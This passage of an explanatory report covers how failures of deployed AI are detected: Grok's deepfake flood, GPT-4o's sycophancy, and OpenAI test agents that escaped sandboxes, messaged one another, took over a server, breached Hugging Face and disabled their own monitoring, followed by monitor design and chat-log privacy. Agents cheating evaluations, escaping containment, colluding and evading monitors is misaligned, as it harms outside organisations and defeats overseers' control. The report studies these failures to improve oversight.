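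The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to the site. In early December, Vergnolle still described the case as a test of whether the EU can enforce its existing rules (*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026).

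On 2 December, a separate EU ban on AI systems that undress people without their consent took effect. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that removing content after the harm is done "is not nearly enough", according to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*.

### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI could roll back

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Some users reported that it had supported delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

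OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks made before the update's release. The standard tests, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares users' reactions to the new version with other users' reactions to the old one, people seemed to like the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but its release process included no test for sycophancy. It trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

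The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because people often like flattery. OpenAI had also begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal, which it believes contributed to the problem. The company was therefore partly judging the model by the same kind of user approval it had used to train it.

| Date in April 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | OpenAI begins to release the update |
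| Friday 25 | All users have it |
| Sunday 27 | OpenAI recognises the problem and changes the model's standing instructions that night |
| Monday 28 | OpenAI begins to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

Detection took about three days, and the first countermeasure followed within hours. OpenAI could respond this quickly because every ChatGPT answer comes from its servers, so replacing the model there changes the next answer for everyone without users having to install anything.

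The rollback could not change what people had already read or done. OpenAI acknowledged that the update had validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Monday's rollback would not have restored the job of someone who resigned on Saturday because ChatGPT praised the idea. OpenAI's account does not include an estimate of how many people acted on such answers.

### Released models

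People who download an open-weight model can run it on their own computers. The developer does not receive their requests, so it has no logs to search and cannot measure how much they use the model. It can publish a safer version, but it cannot make anyone switch. A licence may forbid certain uses, but the developer cannot see who is breaking it.

Roop and FaceFusion are open-source programs that run face-swapping models on a user's own machine. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, report that users had copied such tools thousands of times on GitHub before anyone was responsible for overseeing them. No single company controls the copies, and no regulator can recall them from anonymous users around the world. By contrast, Uber could immediately suspend its whole self-driving programme after one of its cars was involved in a fatal crash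 in 2018.

A developer can monitor a model that runs on its own servers, but it still has to choose to do so. xAI, for example, could have examined every request to Grok. Conger and colleagues compare Grok with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. At its average rate, Grok posted that many sexualised images in about four hours. A video takes more work than an image, and CCDH's definition of a sexualised image is broad, so the comparison shows only how much faster a popular hosted service can spread such material.

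### Stopping harmful content before it spreads

In a gradual release, an operator first gives a new feature to a small share of users and decides in advance what result will make it stop. X could have offered image editing to 1% of users and stopped if staff found a sexualised child in a daily check of 600 random images. At ten seconds an image, each check would have taken 100 minutes. If 0.5% of the images showed a sexualised child, as in CCDH's sample, the first 600 would have had a 95% chance of including one.

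The weakness of this check is that the first users may not behave like later ones. People copied one another on X, especially after Musk's post, so a small group before Christmas might have made few such requests. X would have had to repeat the check as the feature spread.

The stopping rule must also be based on the right measurements. OpenAI's A/B test was already a small release, and its results looked good. A longer test with the same measurements would probably have looked good too. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to stop a release over testers' concerns even if the numbers look good.

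Alerts on the volume of requests are simple to set up. Before 31 December, Grok's account posted about 35,000 images a day. Over the next nine days it averaged about 490,000 a day, so an alert set at three times the normal volume would almost certainly have gone off early. But a harmless craze would trigger the same alert, so the operator also needs to know what people are asking for, for example by counting requests to remove clothing. Users can avoid a word filter by using code words, so staff should check a sample of the images as well.

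An operator can also limit sharing. X could have shown the altered picture only to the person who asked for it, or blocked Grok from editing photos in other people's posts. In AI Forensics' sample, 95% of the posts that mentioned Grok were replies to someone else. Such a limit would have slowed the spread, though users could still have saved and uploaded pictures themselves.

However, private images are harder for outsiders to find. Grok.com keeps users' creations private by default and does not show when they were made, so WIRED's dozens of examples are a poor guide to the total. An operator that makes outputs private has to do the checking that journalists and researchers could otherwise do.

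### Finding copies afterwards

On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X. Even after X had removed a post, anyone with the image file's direct address could still open the image. X controlled those files and could have deleted them, but it could not delete the copies on people's phones.

To find copies, platforms can use digital fingerprints, which are short codes that a program calculates from a picture. The strictest kind changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only identical files. Other fingerprints tolerate small changes. A simple version works like this:

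1. The program shrinks the picture to a grid of grey squares, nine across and eight down.
2. It compares each square with the one to its right and writes 1 if the right-hand square is brighter and 0 if it is not. This gives 64 digits.
3. When someone uploads another picture, the program calculates its digits and counts how many differ from each fingerprint on a list of known images.
4. If only a few digits differ, the program treats the upload as a copy.

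Choosing how many digits may differ involves the same trade-off as setting an alarm limit. If the digits were random, two unrelated pictures would differ in ten or fewer about once in 100 million comparisons. A platform that compared each of 100 million pictures a day with 23,000 known images would then get about 23,000 false matches daily. Allowing at most five digits to differ would reduce this to about one, but more altered copies would get through. Real pictures resemble one another more than random digits do, so a platform would need longer fingerprints or a person to check the matches.

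Fingerprint matching can miss a picture that has been mirrored, cropped or placed in a collage, although a platform can add the mirrored version to its list. Image generators create a more basic problem, because after a platform blocks one picture, a user can make another from the same photo, and the new picture has a different fingerprint. Matching also works only on sites that use the list.

Origin marks show that an AI system made a picture. A mark can be a signed note attached to the file or a faint pattern in the pixels. A screenshot removes the note. The pattern may survive a screenshot, but heavy editing or redrawing the picture with another AI model can destroy it. Someone who runs a downloaded model can often switch off the step that adds the mark.

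A label would have done little to help Grok's victims, since the pictures appeared under Grok's own name. One woman who found a sexualised image of herself on 5 January already knew it was fake when she told the account to delete it immediately. Marks are more useful when a picture might deceive people, or when an operator wants to trace a copy to the account that requested it.

| Practice | Before publication | After publication | How people get around it |
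|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual release with a stopping rule | Limits how many people can produce harmful content | Stops new content but does not remove old content | Misuse starts only after the feature reaches more users |
| Alerts on volume and type of request | Can trigger a pause or a block | Show when a failure began and how large it was | Code words, or many small accounts |
| Limits on sharing | Keep a picture from becoming public automatically | Can disable links on the operator's own site | Saving the picture and uploading it elsewhere |
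| Fingerprint matching | Blocks new uploads of known pictures | Finds copies on participating sites | Cropping, mirroring, or generating a new picture |
| Origin marks | Add a label or a traceable code | Help people recognise and trace a copy | Screenshots, heavy editing, or another model |

Removal deadlines have a similar weakness. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US and the UK now require platforms to take down AI-generated intimate images within 48 hours. At Grok's average rate, about 550,000 more sexualised images would appear in that time.

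### What a count of 296 deepfake incidents cannot measure

Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 deepfake incidents that the AI Incident Database recorded between March 2017 and September 2025. As with the posts about scheming, a rise in this count could come from greater risk, wider use or more reporting.

Nobody knows how many people use deepfake tools, so the researchers estimated the number from the GitHub stars of eight such tools, giving older stars less weight. They also adjusted for public attention, using Google searches for "deepfake". The adjusted risk rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months, whereas the unadjusted number of incidents surged only in 2023. But people can star a program without using it, and the estimate excludes anyone who uses only a hosted service such as Grok.

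The data also could not show whether anyone had the problem under control. The researchers' full classification labelled the later period "endemic mitigated", meaning that controls were limiting the harm. They made a reasonable judgement, separate from the counts, to use "endemic unmitigated" instead because they knew of no measure that had substantially reduced the risk.

The researchers could check their method on self-driving cars, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision. These reports were only weakly correlated with the AI Incident Database (0.12, where 1 is perfect). The two sources put the same month in the same risk category 15% of the time, compared with the 10% expected by chance. There are no mandatory reports of deepfakes to compare with, so an error of this size would go unnoticed.

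A count of incidents also doesn't show how large each one was. A database could record Grok's eleven days as one incident, the same as a single fake video of a politician.

Searching for the content directly avoids some of these problems. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes, leaked celebrity pictures or similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found results for 50 members, 46 of them women. Manipulated images of eight of the women were live on the sites. Many other results were pages that linked a member's name to an undressing app, or search entries for content that might have disappeared or never existed. This method does not depend on a victim's complaint or a news report, but it needs a name and a list of sites to search, so it would not find a fake picture of a schoolgirl in her classmates' private chat.

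## How did developers learn that their AI agents had entered other organisations' systems?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI did not recognise that its agents were involved until 20 July, although in late May some of its staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission.

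AI agents operate other software, often taking many steps without a person approving each one. Outsiders could count Grok's images in public posts, but an agent's actions mostly leave traces in the developer's logs and in those of the organisation it has entered. One of the two therefore usually has to notice the intrusion.

### Internal tests with the safeguards off

Most of the known cases arose in developers' internal tests, not in products customers were using. OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the evaluation in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate the agents from the internet and the company's other systems. It switched off the safeguards that its products have because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities.

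Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The research model did most of the work. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this model may fall outside Europe's duty to report serious incidents because it was not meant for release. OpenAI concluded that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the evaluation's solutions, which seemed likely to be on Hugging Face.

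After the incident, OpenAI measured the effect of the missing safeguards and found that ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. If that result holds, customers faced a much smaller risk than the July events suggest. Hugging Face did not have that protection, and it had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests.

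### What OpenAI's staff knew before the break-in

The dates below come mainly from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. Two outside research firms, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had asked the firms to assess the agents' behaviour, so the account of what OpenAI's staff knew and decided comes largely from the company itself.

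| Date in 2026 | Event | What people knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents on an internal server | OpenAI established this date in its later investigation |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission | Around this time, an internal team notices both the messages and the internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about activity in the research network | On-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop |
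| 4–5 July | The internal server fails under heavy use by agents, and a monitoring alert follows | Responders find that agents have taken control of the server and shut it down |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume | OpenAI has rebuilt the server and closed the known gaps |
| 8–9 July | Agents reach the internet again | OpenAI's monitors for agents' behaviour are not running on these evaluations |
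| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects an intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face the next day, as a customer |
| 19 July | A security tool raises an alert about agents inside OpenAI's own systems | Staff investigate, without yet suspecting a connection |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence | OpenAI recognises its agents' role and stops the evaluation |

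The messages between agents in May were a clearer warning than the internet access. OpenAI means agents to stay isolated from one another in most of its training and testing, so an agent that left a note for another was usually doing something the setup should have prevented. Some research runs, however, had permission to use the web. An alarm on every connection would have flagged those runs too, unless it had a list of which runs could go online.

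Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI knew by late May that models in testing were using a software flaw to reach the internet. Testing continued, and nothing in the company's timeline suggests that anyone who could have stopped the tests was told.

### Why the tests continued

The security tool successfully raised an alert on 27 June, a day after agents had gained control of the internal server. The people who investigated correctly traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run, and knew that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network. They still advised against stopping the run. Staff probably found the alert easier to dismiss because ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so they would expect its traffic to look like hacking.

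They also lost a chance to examine the server because they let the run continue. Responders did not discover that agents controlled it until 5 July, nine days after the takeover, when they investigated why the server had stopped working.

The response on 5 and 6 July was much more thorough. OpenAI took the server offline, withdrew the agents' credentials, blocked the vulnerable functions and told the software's maker about the flaw. A company should take these steps when it finds a security flaw, but they did not change the agents, which still had the same task and the same tendency to look for a way out. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and a day later agents were communicating and reaching the internet by other means.

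According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know at that point about the message board or why it mattered. On-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May. Three groups inside the company had each seen part of the problem, but the people deciding whether to resume had not combined this information.

The research agents that set up a new message board on 8 July had been in training while the earlier board existed. Axios reports that the training sometimes rewarded agents for solving a task by unintended methods, which can make such behaviour more common. Stopping in May might therefore have made the model less likely to behave this way, as well as making the server safer.

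Press reports suggest why people missed or discounted the signs. Four people familiar with OpenAI's training told Reuters that the company often ran several evaluations at once, that staff could not always keep up with the data, and that the models ran on a separate system without monitoring by default. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* summarises these findings and quotes an anonymous employee, who told TIME that models had broken out of sandboxes before and that the company always tried to patch them. If staff were used to escapes, they would have seen another one as a routine problem to fix.

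OpenAI says that before July it mainly monitored the written reasoning of the coding agents its employees used, and paid less attention to research runs. It now accepts that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response.

These decisions may have been more reasonable than they look in hindsight. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar alerts its staff handled that spring, or how many were harmless. Stopping the run of 27 June might have achieved little by itself, because the break-in came from later runs on a rebuilt server. To prevent it, someone would have had to conclude that the agents were the problem and keep all such tests stopped until the company could contain the agents.

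### How Hugging Face detected the intrusion

Hugging Face detected the break-in without OpenAI's help. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week". The intrusion began on Saturday 11 July, so detection probably took two to four days.

Hugging Face collects security records from its servers and uses a language model to separate the significant ones from routine activity. SecurityBrief UK reports that this system flagged the intrusion by connecting several signals, none of which was enough to reveal it alone. Hugging Face then ran its own AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct what had happened and identify which credentials the intruder had touched and which actions were decoys.

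A leading US model refused to help with this work because it could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, according to Express Computer's *When the sandbox breaks*. Hugging Face could run that model on its own machines, so the stolen credentials in the log did not have to leave the company. An operator that plans to investigate incidents with AI should check beforehand that its chosen model will assist.

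Detection was easier for Hugging Face than for OpenAI in one respect. Nobody had permission to run code on Hugging Face's production servers from outside, so any sign of it was cause for alarm. OpenAI's research network had many agents that had been instructed to hack something, so its staff had to judge which of their actions went beyond what was allowed.

Even so, detection came too late to prevent the damage. Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, much of it within 13 hours. To stop such an intrusion halfway, a company would have to recognise it within about six hours, even at night or, as in this case, at a weekend.

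Hugging Face blamed an "autonomous AI agent system" in its announcement but did not name a developer. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had already brought in the FBI by the time OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents.

### How OpenAI made the connection

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to ask whether the intruder had taken any of its data. Reuters and a co-founder of Hugging Face said the companies first made contact around 20 July, but they may have meant the first conversation about OpenAI's agents.

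OpenAI discovered the break-in at Hugging Face through an alert about other agent activity. On 19 July, a security tool detected unusual activity in OpenAI's internal systems, to which agents in later test runs had gained extensive access. OpenAI says these agents' actions played no part in the break-in, which had ended six days earlier. While investigating them, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored outside the company. On 20 July they warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the intrusion into its systems. Hugging Face's investigators had also come across the name of an OpenAI server.

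If the agents had caused no alarm that weekend, OpenAI might have learned of its role later, possibly from Hugging Face. The length of its detection delay depends on what counts as the start of the failure:

| Start of the failure | Delay until 20 July |
|---|---|
| 26 May, when agents first reached the internet through the internal server | 55 days |
| 9 July, when agents left the sandbox used in the July tests | 11 days |
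| 11 July, when the break-in at Hugging Face began | 9 days |

The response was much faster. OpenAI stopped the active ExploitGym runs on 20 July and disclosed the incident the next day. By 23 July it had reported that all work with the research model's family had been shut down, but it found and stopped one more version on 29 July.

OpenAI could have detected the break-in up to four days sooner by searching its own logs for contact between its test runs and Hugging Face. By 16 July, it knew from Hugging Face's announcement that an AI agent system had attacked the platform, and it knew that its own agents had broken out of their test environment and taken over a server less than two weeks earlier. Many connections would have been legitimate, because researchers routinely download models and data from the platform, but runs that were supposed to have no internet access should not have connected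 at all. The search would have come too late to prevent the break-in, but it might have prevented the further intrusion into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

### OpenAI's replay of the incident

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring and tested the new system on records of the July incident. It reported the result on 29 October in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). According to Business Today, the monitor in the test alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. In August, OpenAI had claimed that its monitoring would have alerted staff "more than a day" before the breach.

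The monitor works in stages, which Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news article, describes:

1. Small classifiers scan the model's internal activity for suspicious patterns. They are cheap to run and raise many false alarms.
2. Another model reads the agent's recent reasoning and its use of tools.
3. If the case still looks serious, an investigating agent can go through the whole record of what the monitored agent did.
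4. For sensitive work, a further automatic check compares that record with network logs before the system alerts a person.

OpenAI also sends the second stage a random 5% of the traffic that the classifiers did not flag, to find out what they miss. If they missed 100 similar exchanges, the sample would have a 99% chance of including at least one. A single missed exchange would have a 5% chance of being included, so the sample can help improve the classifiers but offers little protection against a rare event.

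This replay is the best evidence in any of the cases here that a particular monitor would have raised an earlier alert, because OpenAI ran a working system on the agents' recorded behaviour and measured when the alert came. For ChatGPT's cache fault or Copilot's confidential emails, outsiders can only infer from how the failure worked whether a monitor would have raised an earlier alert.

This result comes from OpenAI's test of its own product, and Diario TI notes that no independent check of it has appeared. OpenAI built the extended monitor after the incident, knowing what the agents had done, so the monitor may still miss the next incident. OpenAI also tests its monitors on simulated attacks, but it left the detection rates out of its October publication.

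The recorded agents also came from one generation of models. The monitor relies partly on reading agents' written reasoning, and OpenAI says that advanced models, including its later GPT-6 Astra, have gained more control over what that reasoning reveals. Replaying July's records cannot show how well the monitor works on those models.

False alarms already limit how OpenAI uses the system. In August, the company described round-the-clock calls to staff for the most severe alerts. By October, according to Diario TI, only alerts from the training of its most advanced models could trigger calls at night. OpenAI had limited alerts about other traffic to working hours and switched off those about employees' coding agents.

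The July break-in arose from an evaluation, so this rule could affect whether staff read an alert before the break-in began. If the replayed alert belonged to the night of Thursday 9 July, when agents got past the network controls, staff might have read it on Friday morning, about a day before the break-in. If the same events had started 24 hours later, the break-in would have begun on Sunday, but staff might not have read Friday night's alert until Monday.

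### Earlier signals and the new rules for acting on them

The replayed alert would have come after several real ones:

| Signal | Time before the break-in of 11 July | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team's observation, around 26 May | About 46 days | Documented signal |
| Security alert, 27 June | 14 days | Documented signal |
| Alert after the server failure, 5 July | 6 days | Documented signal |
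| Alert from the new monitor | More than 30 hours | Replay test |

OpenAI's staff had far more time to respond to the signals they received than the new monitor would have given them. The new alert would have been easier to interpret, because it would have reported agents outside their sandbox, while the alert of 27 June reported odd network traffic. But the replay cannot show what people would have done next, and on 27 June they found the cause of the alert and let the run continue.

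For this reason, the changes to OpenAI's escalation rules may matter more than the monitor. The company now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they receive a severe alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. In June, the run continued unless someone made a case for stopping it. OpenAI is also defining which behaviour staff must report upwards, and who may pause a test or approve restarting it.

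The rule would probably have stopped the run on 27 June, because staff had confirmed that the activity was real, but this is an inference, since no replay can test a human decision. However, each false alarm that staff cannot clear in half an hour would interrupt expensive work, and a team that has stopped several harmless runs will feel pressure to clear the next alert quickly. OpenAI is working on an automatic pause for cases where nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes, so that stopping a run would not depend on someone answering the call.

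### The incident of September 2026

On 20 September, an OpenAI model in a training run reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. According to Business Today, the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still under way. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for its most advanced models while it strengthened their containment.

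In July, the company took 11 days after the agents' escape to recognise that they had attacked someone. The September figures cover less of the process, because they end when the review began. They are still a large improvement, and the evidence is in one respect better than a replay, because the people on duty acted without knowing the outcome.

Staff could review the alert quickly on Sunday 20 September because it came from the training of an advanced model, the only kind of work for which they were on call at all hours. An alert from an evaluation might have had to wait until Monday. The company was also unusually vigilant after two months of public criticism, and such vigilance tends to fade.

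One success is little evidence of how often the monitor fails, because a failure might leave no trace until somebody else reports it. Alerts must also be outside an agent's control, since agents at OpenAI weakened their own monitoring in October 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

The sandbox failed in September, as it had in July. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, presents sandboxes as one layer of protection, along with monitoring, training models to behave well and blocking dangerous actions.

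### Intrusions that developers found by looking back

The July incident prompted developers to search their old records, where they found more cases. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta each said that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests, Axios reports. Anthropic's models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests dating back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported at the end of July. Anthropic discovered the breaches in a later review, so they may have gone unnoticed for as long as three and a half months.

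OpenAI's agents entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. OpenAI learned of it in August, and a report followed in September. *What Also Happened*, by the blogger thezvi, lists this case among a series of disclosures that came out piece by piece.

These delays are much longer than the nine days in the Hugging Face case, mainly because nobody was looking. Hugging Face had an active security team that noticed an intruder and announced it. Where the affected organisation noticed nothing, no outside event prompted the developer to check until the July incident.

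A review of old records also depends on what the reviewers look for. In September, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and used them to probe the platform as early as 13 May. Two outside experts considered his findings consistent with the agents' known behaviour, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. OpenAI's August report had covered the use of one stolen credential on 13 May, but researchers thought the probing went further. They found no evidence that it led to a breach.

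Wiedermann-Moeller argues that catching this in May could have prevented the July break-in. That is plausible but hard to establish, since OpenAI learned of other unauthorised activity that month and continued its tests. His discovery is better evidence about OpenAI's review. The company had spent weeks investigating its agents' dealings with Hugging Face, yet an outsider without access to its internal logs found activity that its public report had not fully described.

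OpenAI has acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders made them public. Researchers have linked its agents to activity on a dormant German wiki and on RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages.

By late September, OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations whose security controls its models might have bypassed or whose services they might have disrupted. It was still reviewing its records and notifying others as it identified them. An organisation that has not detected the intrusion has no reason to change its passwords or look for damage until it is notified.

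## Can AI use be monitored without creating new privacy risks?

OpenAI could trace its agents' intrusions weeks or months later because it had kept records of what they did. When customers use a product, the same kind of record contains what they typed and what the system answered, which may include a diagnosis, a contract or a password. Operators need these records to find failures, but stored records can leak long after a conversation has ended. The leaks through share buttons and serving software happened while people were using a product.

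### Three leaks of stored data

| Case | Origin | What leaked | Who found it | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | A log database without a password | Over a million log entries, including chats | An outside security firm | Unknown |
| Mixpanel, November 2025 | A fraudulent text message | Names, email addresses and rough locations of some OpenAI users, but no chats | Mixpanel itself | Unknown; OpenAI received the data 16 days after the discovery |
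| 302.ai, August 2026 | Cloud storage open to the public | 17.6 million files, including over 144,000 chat logs | Outside researchers | At least five weeks |

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company whose chatbot became famous in January 2025. The security firm Wiz checked which of DeepSeek's systems were reachable from the internet and "within minutes" found a database that anyone could control. Its logs contained conversations in plain text and access keys to DeepSeek's systems. DeepSeek promptly closed the database after Wiz reported it. Wiz announced the find on 29 January, according to Fortune (2025). The logs went back to 6 January, but the leak may have started later, or earlier if DeepSeek had deleted older entries.

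OpenAI used Mixpanel to track how people used the website where developers manage their accounts. Jungco (2025), in *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach*, reports that the attack on Mixpanel began with a fraudulent text message. Mixpanel noticed on 9 November that an intruder had copied a dataset, and it gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November. OpenAI published *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) the next day. In December, OpenAI corrected its description of who was affected to include some ChatGPT users who had written to the help centre or logged in to the developer site, and said it had already notified them in November.

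302.ai sells access to many companies' models through one account. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* dates the discovery of the company's exposed storage to 2 August 2026. The researchers told the company on 11 August and saw on 8 September that the storage had been closed. It may therefore have stayed open for up to four weeks after the warning, which is a long time, although TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* calls the company's response prompt. Nobody outside the company knows when the exposure began or who else copied the files.

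Only DeepSeek's leak exposed conversations from monitoring data, which were logs of how its services were running. Mixpanel also held monitoring data, but it was about visits to a website. The 302.ai files were mostly ordinary service data, such as pictures, videos and documents that customers had made or uploaded. A company would hold most of these files even if it did no monitoring. Monitoring adds another copy of the conversation, which needs its own protection.

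### Reducing what a leak exposes

The simplest protection is to delete records sooner. If a service stores a million conversations a day and keeps them for 30 days, a thief who copies the database once gets 30 million. With a seven-day limit, the thief gets 7 million. The limit helps less when a leak lasts a long time, because someone can keep copying:

Days of conversations exposed = days kept + days the leak lasts

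The dates at 302.ai imply a leak of at least 37 days. For a 37-day leak, cutting retention from 30 days to seven reduces the period of data exposed only from 67 days to 44. Customers also expect to find their old files, so an operator can't delete service data as freely as its logs.

Removing identifiers makes the remaining records less harmful. The travel company could replace each account number in its log with a random code and store the list that links codes to customers elsewhere. Its check for mismatched accounts would still work, since it only tests whether two codes differ.

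Identifying details are harder to remove from the text itself. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) had a small Claude model summarise 100 invented medical conversations and told it to leave out identifying details. The person's age remained in 22% of the summaries and their gender in 53%. Neither detail identifies anyone on its own, but the two might when combined with a rare illness and a home town.

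Separate access rights limit what each employee can see. An engineer investigating slow replies needs times and error codes, not the conversation. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which applies to its most capable models, no employee can read stored business conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as after an automatic system has flagged one, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter. Such rights protect against a curious employee or a stolen staff password. They would not have helped DeepSeek's users, because anyone could open the database without logging in.

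A company can check for open storage by scanning its systems from outside. A program on a computer with no special access tries every web address, database and storage folder that the company owns, and alerts staff if any of them returns data without a password. The evidence for this method is strong, because Wiz ran essentially the same check on DeepSeek's live system and found the fault. A daily scan could have alerted DeepSeek within about a day of the database becoming public. At 302.ai, a scan could have found the problem without outside researchers, but somebody would still have had to act on the alert. Scans also miss any storage that isn't on the company's list, and they would not have stopped the intrusion at Mixpanel, where the attacker got in by deceiving someone.

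To protect data held by suppliers, an operator has to rely mainly on limiting what it sends them and on the contract. Counting visits to a page doesn't require names or email addresses, so OpenAI could probably have sent Mixpanel random codes instead. A contract can also set deadlines for deleting old data and for handing over affected records after a breach. If OpenAI's contract had required handover within three days, it would have received the dataset by 12 November instead of on 25 November, provided Mixpanel could identify it that quickly. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel after the breach and said it was tightening its security requirements for all suppliers.

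### How Clio analyses conversations that nobody reads

An operator can answer some questions without letting staff read conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built for this purpose and now calls Anthropic Insights. Suppose Maria from Leeds asks Claude how to appeal against the refusal of a disability benefit. In a research run, Clio would process her conversation like this:

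1. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Maria's becomes "help with appealing a benefit decision".
2. A program converts the summaries into lists of numbers and groups those that are similar.
3. The system discards any group with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. A model reads a sample of the summaries in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
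5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any that could identify a person, a small group or a particular organisation.

The analyst sees a title such as "Appeals against benefit decisions" and the number of conversations, but not Maria's name or her question. In 2024, processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This shows that Clio can sort conversations by topic, which is easier than recognising that an answer was wrong or contained someone else's data.

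Clio has still found problems that a check of single conversations would miss. In one large group of conversations, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were working together to produce spam. Clio also showed that Anthropic's automatic filters often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text.

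For safety work of this kind, however, Anthropic turns off two of the protections by keeping small groups and skipping the final privacy check. A few authorised employees can also trace the results to individual accounts, because they must identify an account to ban it. The privacy tests of Clio's research version are therefore weak evidence of how well the version that Anthropic uses against abuse protects privacy.

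### What Clio cannot find

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. In research runs, the minimum group size makes rare failures even harder to find. Suppose a chatbot gives a user a stranger's address in one of every 10,000 conversations, and an operator analyses 250,000 conversations. About 25 would contain the failure. Clio would probably scatter them among groups about travel, shopping or whatever else the users were asking about. Even if it put all 25 in one group, it would discard that group if the minimum were 50.

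The results also depend on how the analyst words the question. If the question asks what went wrong in each conversation and offers no way to answer "nothing", Claude will name a fault every time. In a 2026 pilot, three outside research groups used the system to study roughly 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic found such errors hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations behind a result. It removed one set of answers from the University of Oxford's data because it suspected a badly phrased question had produced misleading groupings.

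Clio is therefore good for deciding where to look, but an operator that wants to know whether a particular failure occurred still has to check each record for it.

### Whether the summaries can leak

Tamkin and colleagues also ran Clio on 5,000 real conversations and found no group description containing private data. The strength of this evidence depends more on the number of descriptions than on the number of conversations. If groups averaged 50 conversations, there were about 100 descriptions, and finding no private data in them shows only that the leak rate was probably below 3%.

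Annamalai and colleagues tested a harder case. They added the invented medical conversations to real ones from a public collection and ran their own copy of Clio on them. Their attacker already knew some facts about a patient, could add conversations to the data, and tried to learn the patient's illness from the group descriptions. With the most vulnerable of four model families, the attacker extracted the illness in 65% of cases and was almost never wrong. The share was 17% with Claude models.

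The attack became much less effective as the amount of data grew. These results are for Claude models and an attacker who knew five of the patient's symptoms:

| Conversations analysed | Patients whose illness the attacker extracted |
|---|---|
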